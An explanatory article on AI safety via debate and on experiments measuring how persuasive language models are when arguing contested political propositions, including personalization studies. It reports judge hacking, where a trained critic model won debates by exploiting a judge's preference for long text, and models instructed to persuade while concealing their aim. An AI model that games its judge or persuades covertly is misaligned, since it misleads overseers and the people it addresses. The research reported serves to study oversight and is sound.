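# Persuasiveness and correctness in debates between AI and humans on contested propositions

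## Debate, judges and contested propositions

In artificial intelligence, debate is a technique in which two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question and a judge decides which of them won. The judge is a person or a weaker AI system, and the verdict can be used as a training signal, so that the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Since 2024, a separate group of researchers has had language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, argue with members of the public about disputed social and political questions. These researchers measure how far people change their minds, whichever side the model argues for, whereas researchers who study judged debate test whether the right answer wins.

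### The 2018 proposal

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues considered tasks too complicated for people to judge this way, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for its reader to find. They proposed adding a second AI system with an incentive to find the flaw and point it out.

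In the simplest version of the game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Both can be copies of one model playing against itself, as in the programs that mastered Go. To save human time, a model that predicts human verdicts can replace the judge in most games. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

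Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bali, because it sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees all the possible arguments and replies, which form a tree far too large to read. A debate follows a single path through that tree. If both debaters are strong, each would have taken a better path if one existed, so the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree.

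In the mathematical version of the argument, an algorithm H replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the problems in the class P. If one system may offer an answer x for H to check, the condition becomes ∃x H(q, x) ("there is an x that H accepts"), which defines the larger class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) ("there is an x that H accepts whatever the opponent replies"). Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, and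 Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

With real judges, debate depends on the debate proposal's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) states the premise as it being harder to lie *convincingly* than to refute a lie, which makes the judge's role clearer. If the premise holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as persuasively as they can. Whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, as the proposal acknowledges.

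Irving and colleagues worried that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat, because people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic. They also conceded that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. But they argued that rewarding both debaters for honesty would make matters worse. Such a rule needs a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and without one the two systems could collude on a consistent set of lies.

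Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also asked whether the premise holds beyond easily fact-checked statements, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments with human judges, describes debate as an amplifier. Judges who correct a bias once someone exposes it will get better answers with debate than without it, but if they enjoy hearing the bias confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm it.

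"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) included a small experiment in which two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, also a program, could not see. Before the debate, each program claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they then took turns revealing single pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time after a six-pixel debate. When the program making the false claim could change its digit during the debate, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent.

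This arrangement, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, is called information asymmetry, and many later experiments use it. The experimenters wanted to supervise systems that think better than people, but none were available for most tasks, so they gave the debaters extra knowledge as a makeshift substitute for greater intelligence.

### Where an answer could come from

To score a debate, experimenters need ground truth, meaning an answer that they accept as correct and can compare with the judge's verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains why this is a problem for research on debate. The method is for questions with no other source of truth, since anyone who had such a source would train on it directly. But without one, nobody can tell whether a debate produced the right answer.

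The usual compromise is to withhold the known answers during the debate and use them afterwards to check the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where they trained a language model by debate on mathematics problems. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the known answers, which the researchers used only to assess the effects of the training.

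The propositions that people and machines debate fall into three kinds, according to where an answer could come from.

**Checkable facts**, such as the answers to mathematics problems or to questions about a document's contents, are ones that somebody can look up or compute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges who didn't have access to the full text of a story had to work out which answer to a question about it the question's writer had marked as correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective puzzles with a known culprit.

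**Disputed facts with an expert answer** divide the public more than they divide specialists. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. For the COVID-19 claims, they recruited some judges who shared the scientific consensus and some who were sceptical of it, and scored them all against the same answer key. A sceptic could reject the scoring, because the experimenters in such a study rely for the correct answers on experts whom some of the judges distrust.

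**Questions of value or policy**, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", have no answer key. Evidence about what uniforms cost and whether they reduce bullying is relevant, but two people who agreed on all the evidence could still answer differently because one cares more about children's freedom and the other more about order. From here on, a "contested proposition" means a statement on which informed people disagree and for which no agreed answer key exists.

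The definition leaves open whether a contested proposition has a right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats the right answer to a hard question as a meaningful idea, and describes it as roughly what a person would say with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases. The paper expects some disagreements to remain even then. This kind of answer can't be used to score a judge's decisions. Some questions are also hard to classify. Carro and colleagues class as subjective the question of whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, but it is at least partly a prediction that events could one day settle.

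In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) selected contested propositions from 60 candidate topics. They had 20 American crowd workers rate each topic on how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. They dropped the ten topics on which opinion was most one-sided, measured by the gap between the numbers of raters who agreed and disagreed, and then the 20 that raters thought hardest to debate. The remaining 30 included whether the penny should stay in circulation, whether animals should be used for research and whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

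Before any rating, they excluded the question of whether human activity is primarily responsible for climate change, because they judged that participants could not argue it without data and research. This rule is sensible for a ten-minute debate between strangers, but it removes the type of proposition on which Rahman and colleagues could mark their judges right or wrong. That is one reason why results from the two lines of research are hard to compare.

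### Two families of experiment

In a persuasion experiment, a persuader, human or machine, tries to change the mind of a persuadee, who states an opinion before and after. The difference between the two stated opinions is the attitude change. Opinions may also shift for other reasons, so the larger studies add a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the average opinion after persuasion minus the average opinion in the control group.

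*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for whatever position the experimenters assigned to them, and the experiments measured persuasion regardless of whether that position was true or wise.

Some persuasion experiments are structured as debates. Salvi and colleagues paired each participant with a human or with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and assigned one to argue for a proposition and the other to argue against it. The two exchanged openings, rebuttals and conclusions, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The working paper covers 820 people, and the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta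 Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), covers 900. Nobody declares a winner in this format. Each participant is both debater and audience, and may have argued for a view they do not hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison to elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

In a judged debate the debaters make no attempt to convince each other. They address a third party, who picks a side. How often judges pick a given debater's side is that debater's win rate, and where ground truth exists the experimenters can also compute accuracy, the share of verdicts that match it. (Some computer scientists also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, keep that practice apart from judged debate, since it has no judge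 to convince.)

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, and the standard one is consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, while the judge asks questions and nobody argues back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that an adviser who shows no contrary evidence may have none or may be hiding it. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to present whatever the adviser left out.

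Experimenters must also allow for prior belief, which is what a judge or debater thought before the debate. A judge who already knew the answer will score well even after a bad debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged the groups so that about half began with a false general belief. They could then count corrections, where the arguments moved a judge from wrong to right, separately from corruptions, where the arguments moved a judge from right to wrong.

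Persuasion studies measure how far a person's opinion moves, while debate studies measure which side the judge picks. Moving someone from 20 to 35 on a 100-point agreement scale is a large persuasive effect, even though that person still disagrees. In a judged debate, a debater gets a complete win even if the judge hesitated until the end and only slightly preferred their side.

### Winning without being right

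Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors or biases rather than by being right. Researchers have repeatedly found it in experiments where the correct answer was known. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of their detective debates with devices such as padding, jargon and logical fallacies, which shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The average pools cases where that side accused the true culprit with cases where it accused an innocent suspect. Kenton and colleagues saw judge hacking arise during training. In early runs with no length limit, the critic's objections grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A word limit fixed this but made the objections somewhat less clear, and they suspect that debate training leads to judge hacking by default without such restrictions.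 Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained on their own verdicts without a reference answer. Such training assumes that a model's verdict on a given answer tracks whether the answer is correct, and Zhou found that this assumption fails.

In the mathematics runs, the known answers made it possible to see that the critic was winning and was often wrong. Debates on school uniforms or college admissions have no known answers to check against. Training could still use a judge's votes or attitude change as the reward. Kenton and colleagues name subjective value judgments among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed, and Hackenburg and colleagues have already built a reward model, a model trained to predict a score, that estimates how far a reply will shift a listener's opinion and is used to select replies. Without known answers, it is unclear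 which qualities training would reward in debaters when it rewards them for winning.

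## How a change of mind is measured

Contested propositions have no agreed correct answer, so the same debate can have different winners depending on how experimenters define winning. They may measure how far people's opinions moved, how much further they moved than in a control group, how many opponents changed sides, which side a judge picked, or how convincing people found the arguments.

### The British study

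The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, shows how a large persuasion experiment works. Its three experiments ran online between December 2024 and May 2025, with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

Each participant received one of the 707 political positions at random, for example that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the scores on the second question and combined the three scores. Participants then chatted with one of the 19 models for between 2 and 10 turns and answered the same questions again. They could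 stop after two turns and receive their fee, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The models had instructions to win support for the position without revealing that aim. If a participant already agreed, the model had to push for stronger agreement. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject, such as dogs, e-books or working from home.

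Someone whose rating moves from 40 to 52 has an attitude change of 12 points, but the conversation may not be the cause. People seldom give the same rating twice. Those whose first rating was unusually high or low also tend to give a more moderate one the next time, a pattern called regression to the mean. A control group's ratings change in the same ways, so subtracting its average final rating when calculating the persuasive effect removes these changes.

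Random assignment gives both groups about the same average rating at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for each participant's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 2.94 pp more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation shifted it by 3.60 pp more.

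This is strong evidence that a conversation initially persuades more than a short message does, but it does not show why. A nine-minute exchange takes up more of a person's attention and usually contains more text, so the gain may not come from the model's ability to answer objections. The gain also faded: when the researchers questioned people from the GPT-4o comparison again a month later, the persuasive effect was 3.17 percentage points for the conversation and 3.00 for the message.

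### One debate with two winners

An average rating can hide which listeners changed their ratings. Suppose two debaters argue about whether students should wear school uniforms, and five listeners rate their support before and after the debate. A rating above 50 means the listener is in favour.

| Listener | Before | After | Change | Changed sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 45 | +35 | No, still against |
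| Ben | 15 | 45 | +30 | No, still against |
| Carla | 55 | 40 | −15 | Yes, now against |
| Dev | 60 | 45 | −15 | Yes, now against |
| Ella | 80 | 95 | +15 | No, still in favour |
| **Average** | **44** | **54** | **+10** | |

The debater in favour of uniforms wins by average shift, since support rose by 10 points. She loses if the measure is the share of opponents converted:

*share converted = opponents who end on the debater's side ÷ opponents at the start*

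The debater arguing for uniforms converted neither of the two listeners who opposed them, while her rival converted two of the three who supported them. Support fell from three of the five listeners to one, even though the average rating rose from below the midpoint to above it.

Counting conversions treats a move from 49 to 51 as a success and a move from 10 to 45 as a failure, so the result depends heavily on how many people start near the middle. The average shift includes every point of movement, but large shifts among people who still disagree can outweigh smaller shifts that would change a vote.

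Either measure also needs a control group. If five similar listeners had started at an average of 44, talked about dogs instead of hearing the debate, and ended at 47, the debate's persuasive effect would be 54 − 47 = 7 points rather than 10. Some people near the middle would also have changed sides without hearing any arguments.

If the five listeners judged the debate, the verdict would depend on what the experimenters asked them. They would vote four to one against uniforms if asked which side they now agreed with. If asked who argued better, Ana, Ben and Ella might all choose the debater who had shifted their views, and she would win three to two.

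The average shift among people who initially disagreed does not show how many of them changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training they tested had an effect of 15.9 percentage points among all participants and 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. A shift of 26 points takes someone from 30 to 56, which changes their side, but takes someone who started at 10 only to 36.

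### Feeling persuaded, and acting on it

Asking people how persuasive they found an argument can mislead researchers about how much it changed their minds, though it is quicker than measuring their opinions before and after. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against. Participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed.

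People who already agree have less room to move, but only 3 per cent of participants were at the end of the scale, so Eder and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation. Regression to the mean could also contribute. People with strong opinions tend to give milder answers the second time, which looks like movement towards a chatbot that disagrees and away from one that agrees. Every group in the experiment had a persuasive chatbot, so the results can't separate this effect from persuasion.

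Ratings also did not match changes in opinion in a much smaller experiment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Halfway through, the researchers told them about the sensors. Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive in the second half, but there was no sign that their opinions moved less. The announcement always came at the same point, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

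An average can leave out how many people moved in each direction and how many didn't move. In the same experiment, participants started with a clear opinion in 93 conversations. They moved towards the chatbot's position in 37 of these, moved away from it in 12 and didn't change their opinion in 44.

A change of opinion may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots encouraged British adults to sign real petitions. Signing was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions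 in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, these figures are rough, and a moderate relationship remains possible.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measured only opinions would largely miss the effect on existing supporters.

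### What could distort the results

Besides control groups, the main safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. Because there are so many measures, a researcher who saw the results first could otherwise report average shift if that looked impressive and conversions if it did not. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three experiments and marked the unplanned analyses. For instance, they had planned to estimate how persuasiveness grows with model size across all the models together, but not separately for the models they had fine-tuned themselves. Preregistration does not address problems caused by participants' behaviour.

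Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. An ordinary control group doesn't solve this problem, because someone who has just chatted about dogs has no reason to think the researchers want them to support facial recognition, while someone who has just heard nine minutes of arguments for it might. Comparing two groups that both met a persuader is safer, because both can make the same guess. The comparison between conversations and messages does this, although a long conversation may make the aim more obvious.

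Some evidence suggests that demand effects are small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used voting records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said that they had voted but had not. These people had already given one flattering answer, so they should have been especially likely to give another. Yet the effects on their political opinions were almost the same as for the other participants.

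Neither result rules out demand effects in conversations with an AI, where the persuader's aim may be plainer. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which also measured opinions straight after AI conversations, treats its estimates as upper limits on lasting change. It seems right to read most figures of this kind the same way.

People who already agree strongly cause a different problem, because a participant who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore chose ten issues that had moderate public support in polls. Random assignment puts about as many strong supporters in one group as in another, so the lack of room makes the measured effect smaller without favouring either group. But differences in room can still distort comparisons between studies. Wei and colleagues had the chatbot oppose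 every participant, which leaves more room for movement than a study that also includes people who already agree with the chatbot's position.

Paid volunteers differ from the public, and a control group and preregistration don't correct for that difference. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their main results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. But such weighting can't account for the fact that participants had agreed to take a paid survey. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, acknowledges in *How do AI models persuade?* that people may not choose to have such long political conversations in ordinary life.

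The setting may matter a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation in a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. The study found that hidden persuasion over eight weeks had little effect, possibly because participants seldom came across a persuasive conversation.

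Dropouts can undo the benefits of random assignment. If people who dislike a persuader leave before the final questions, those who remain will make it look more effective than it was. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out of each part of the British study, but in the second experiment 4.9 per cent of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

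Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether dropout mattered by repeating their analyses as if every dropout had kept their original opinion. The effect of GPT-4.5 in that experiment fell from 11.42 to 10.95 pp. The advantage of conversation over a message changed from 3.60 to 3.44 pp for GPT-4.5 and from 2.94 to 3.09 pp for GPT-4o. The check doesn't account for dropouts whose opinions hardened against the model, but there were too few of them to overturn effects of this size.

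Finally, the experimenters decide who argues for what. They assign issues at random so that participants can't choose the topics on which they are easiest to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also balanced the positions politically. Of the ten positions in the first experiment, four leaned towards Labour, four towards the Conservatives and two towards neither.

Salvi and colleagues also assigned sides to the participants in their debates. Someone who spends ten minutes defending a view they don't hold may persuade themselves of it. Because the researchers assigned sides at random in debates against both humans and GPT-4, self-persuasion can't easily explain a difference between the two, but it does make any one person's attitude change harder to interpret.

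In the British study, the models always argued for the position on the list. If a model moved people 10 points towards a policy, the experiment can't show whether it could have moved similar people just as far the other way. Eder and colleagues, by contrast, had their chatbot argue both sides of each topic. Without testing both sides, a large persuasive effect is no evidence that a position had the better arguments.

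## Whether knowing the opponent makes an AI more persuasive

A persuader who knows a listener's age, job and politics can choose arguments to suit that person. Researchers call this personalization, or microtargeting when the messages are political. It matters for debate because a debater who wins by suiting arguments to the audience could win on either side of a question. The best-known evidence that personalization helps an AI comes from the GPT-4 debates run by Salvi and colleagues, but they withdrew the strongest version of that claim in 2026. Larger experiments have found a small benefit or none.

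### The GPT-4 debates

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 American adults through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024, and each took part in one debate. Participants first filled in a survey giving their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website randomly assigned an opponent, a proposition and a side to defend to each participant who had finished the survey.

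The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 3 design, testing every combination of three factors. The opponent was either a human or GPT-4. The opponent either did or did not receive the participant's survey answers. The proposition came from one of three groups of ten, which the researchers had sorted by how strongly people felt about them. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates, for a total of 600 debates on 30 propositions. Half of the debates were between two humans, so the experiment needed 900 people.

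Participants rated the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would defend. They then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again, then guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. When GPT-4 had the survey answers, its instructions were to "astutely use this information to craft arguments that are more likely to persuade".

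The researchers measured each participant's agreement with the opponent's side. For example, a participant assigned to defend school uniforms might rate their support for uniforms at 4 before the debate and 3 after it. Because the opponent argued against uniforms, the researchers would subtract each rating from 6, giving scores of 2 and 3, a move of one point towards the opponent. In debates where one human had the other's survey answers, the researchers counted only the person facing the informed opponent, which left 750 participants.

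### What the 81.2 per cent means

The published results compare each kind of opponent with a baseline of debates between two humans who knew nothing about each other. Each result is the change in the odds that a participant ends with a higher level of agreement with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds from the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
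| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Only the interval for GPT-4 with personal data excludes zero, so that result is statistically significant, while the others could easily be due to chance.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and they grow faster than chances do. If 30 per cent of people end above some level of agreement after debating a human, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44 per cent, or an extra 14 people in every 100.

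Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a share of wins. At odds of 1.812 to 1, GPT-4 with personal data would win 1.812 of every 2.812 contests that had a winner:

*1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4%*

The figure compares two persuaders working on different people. Suppose two participants start with the same opinion, and one debates GPT-4 with access to personal data while the other debates a human. GPT-4 comes out ahead if its participant ends up agreeing with it more than the other participant agrees with the human. The calculation excludes ties, which are common on a five-point scale. The figure is approximate and slightly high, because the formula is exact only for outcomes with two possible values and this one has five. It is not a win rate, because no judge chose between the two sides.

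GPT-4 won 64.4 per cent of the contests, 14.4 points more than the 50 per cent expected if it and its human opponents were equally persuasive. Gizmodo misreported this as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents".

A second misreading is about who GPT-4 was up against. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over a persuader without personal data. The comparison was in fact with humans who lacked the data. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Dividing one GPT-4 estimate by the other isolates the data:

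*1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49*

The best estimate is thus that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. Because of the misreading, the later study's experimenters assumed the benefit was settled and personalized the messages from every model, so they could not test whether personalizing helped.

The original article made a similar but milder mistake. It reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without (P = 0.04). A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The correct P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval for the 49 per cent difference runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. They removed the statement that personalized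 GPT-4 strongly outperforms the ordinary version, and now say this comparison cannot establish an advantage.

GPT-4 with personal data did better than humans without it. It is unclear whether the data made the difference, because the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data was inconclusive. The table shows that GPT-4's advantage over humans was statistically significant only with the data, but this is weak evidence that the data helped, since two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

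### Hardened positions and strongly held views

The odds also don't show which way people moved. On the five-point scale used in Salvi and colleagues' 2024 working paper, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, towards the side they had been defending. People who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved an average of 0.14 points towards their opponent. In every other condition, opinions hardened on average.

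The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own case before reading their opponent's. If so, more than half of the 0.36-point gap between the two conditions arose because participants' views hardened in the human debates but not against the informed GPT-4. Participants moved towards GPT-4's position by only about a seventh of a point.

On the ten propositions about which people felt most strongly, such as whether colleges should consider race in admissions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over humans fell to 64.2 per cent and was no longer significant. It remained significant for the other two groups of propositions. This is weak evidence that people with strong opinions resist personalized arguments, because each group contains only a third of the debates and the confidence interval for the strongest opinions runs from −14.7 to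 +216.1 per cent. In the preregistered version of the analysis, which left out humans with personal data, the effect was significant in all three groups. The researchers had also sorted the propositions using the opinions of a separate set of raters, which, according to the working paper, matched the strength of the participants' own opinions very poorly.

Two other features of the experiment might have favoured GPT-4. First, many humans had to argue for something they did not believe. But when the researchers kept only the human opponents who were defending their own view, the estimated advantage of GPT-4 with personal data rose to 122.8 per cent, with a very wide interval. Second, participants correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent. They may have found it easier to concede a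 point to a machine, or taken a good argument as a sign that their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for participants' guesses about their opponent reduced the advantage only to 70.2 per cent.

### Larger experiments

The British study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a far more precise estimate of how much personal data adds. In the pooled results of its three experiments, personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.34 points, about 20 times as much.

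Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Instructions.** The model's instructions included the participant's first rating of the issue and their explanation of it in their own words.
- **Further training.** The researchers trained models on conversations that had been highly persuasive. About half of the training conversations included the participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, among them age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
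- **Selection of replies.** At each turn, a reward model chose from 12 or 20 possible replies the one it expected to be most persuasive. In half of the conversations, it had the same personal information to help it choose.

No method added more than 1 percentage point in any of the experiments. A lack of useful information is unlikely to explain this result, because the models often had the participant's own reasons for holding the opinion.

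Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages of about 200 words. They collected ten facts, such as age, religion, occupation and party, about each of 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages supporting one of four political positions. Some participants read a message written without facts about them. Others read one tailored to between one and nine of their facts, or to false facts. A control group read nothing. The table shows how much each kind of message changed support, in percentage points relative to the control group.

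| Issue | No facts | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| **Weighted average** | **6.20** | **4.83** | **3.12** |

On average, messages tailored to true facts about the reader did slightly worse than messages written without any, though the difference could be due to chance. But on China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Messages tailored to nine facts were no more persuasive than messages tailored to one. On digital privacy, the tailored messages scored highest, but false facts worked as well as true ones, so a good fit with the reader cannot be the reason.

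Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, predicted that a tailored GPT-4 message would beat a generic one. They tested this on 1,862 Americans in an experiment about immigration and on 1,819 in another about teachers' political views in the classroom. All the approaches they tried moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they would have missed a benefit as small as the one in the British study.

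The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument of each message in one sentence. The full texts of tailored and generic messages differed noticeably, but their summaries largely overlapped. GPT-4 seems to have changed the presentation for each reader while making much the same argument.

The evidence on donations is mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked people to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short appeal for each. Humans wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized appeals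 raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus and generic ones 11.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference worth about a quarter of a cent.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the AI, because the donation figures combine appeals by GPT-4.5 and by human writers. For the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues recruited new human writers and asked them to appeal to people like themselves, but reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic appeals almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated its mismatched appeals at only 4.55. As in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, a mismatch reduced persuasiveness more than correct personalization increased it.

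Personalization can look effective when it hasn't been tested against non-personalized answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from Lin and colleagues. In three political experiments, every participant received personalized answers, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalized answers and found no significant difference.

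Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 407 people in Britain considered an invented plan for flood barriers. They read experts' advice on the budget and then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. These analogies made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, but not when its tone was warm. They also made its answers longer, and the loss was no longer significant after adjusting for length and readability. The experiment shows only that familiar analogies did not help, since it did not test choosing different arguments for different people.

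### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is sample size. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, and their confidence interval for the effect of the data ranges from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds. The gain in the British study, 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, would be less than 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In a simpler analysis of the GPT-4 debates, the margin of error on the average change was ±0.24 points, so the debates could not have detected an effect as small as the British one. Small experiments also tend to reach significance only when chance has inflated the estimate, so their most striking results usually shrink in larger replications.

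The 2026 correction leaves little to explain, because the debate data are about as consistent with a negligible benefit from personalization as with a large one. This does not prove that the benefit in debates is negligible, and features of the debates may have made personal data more useful there than elsewhere.

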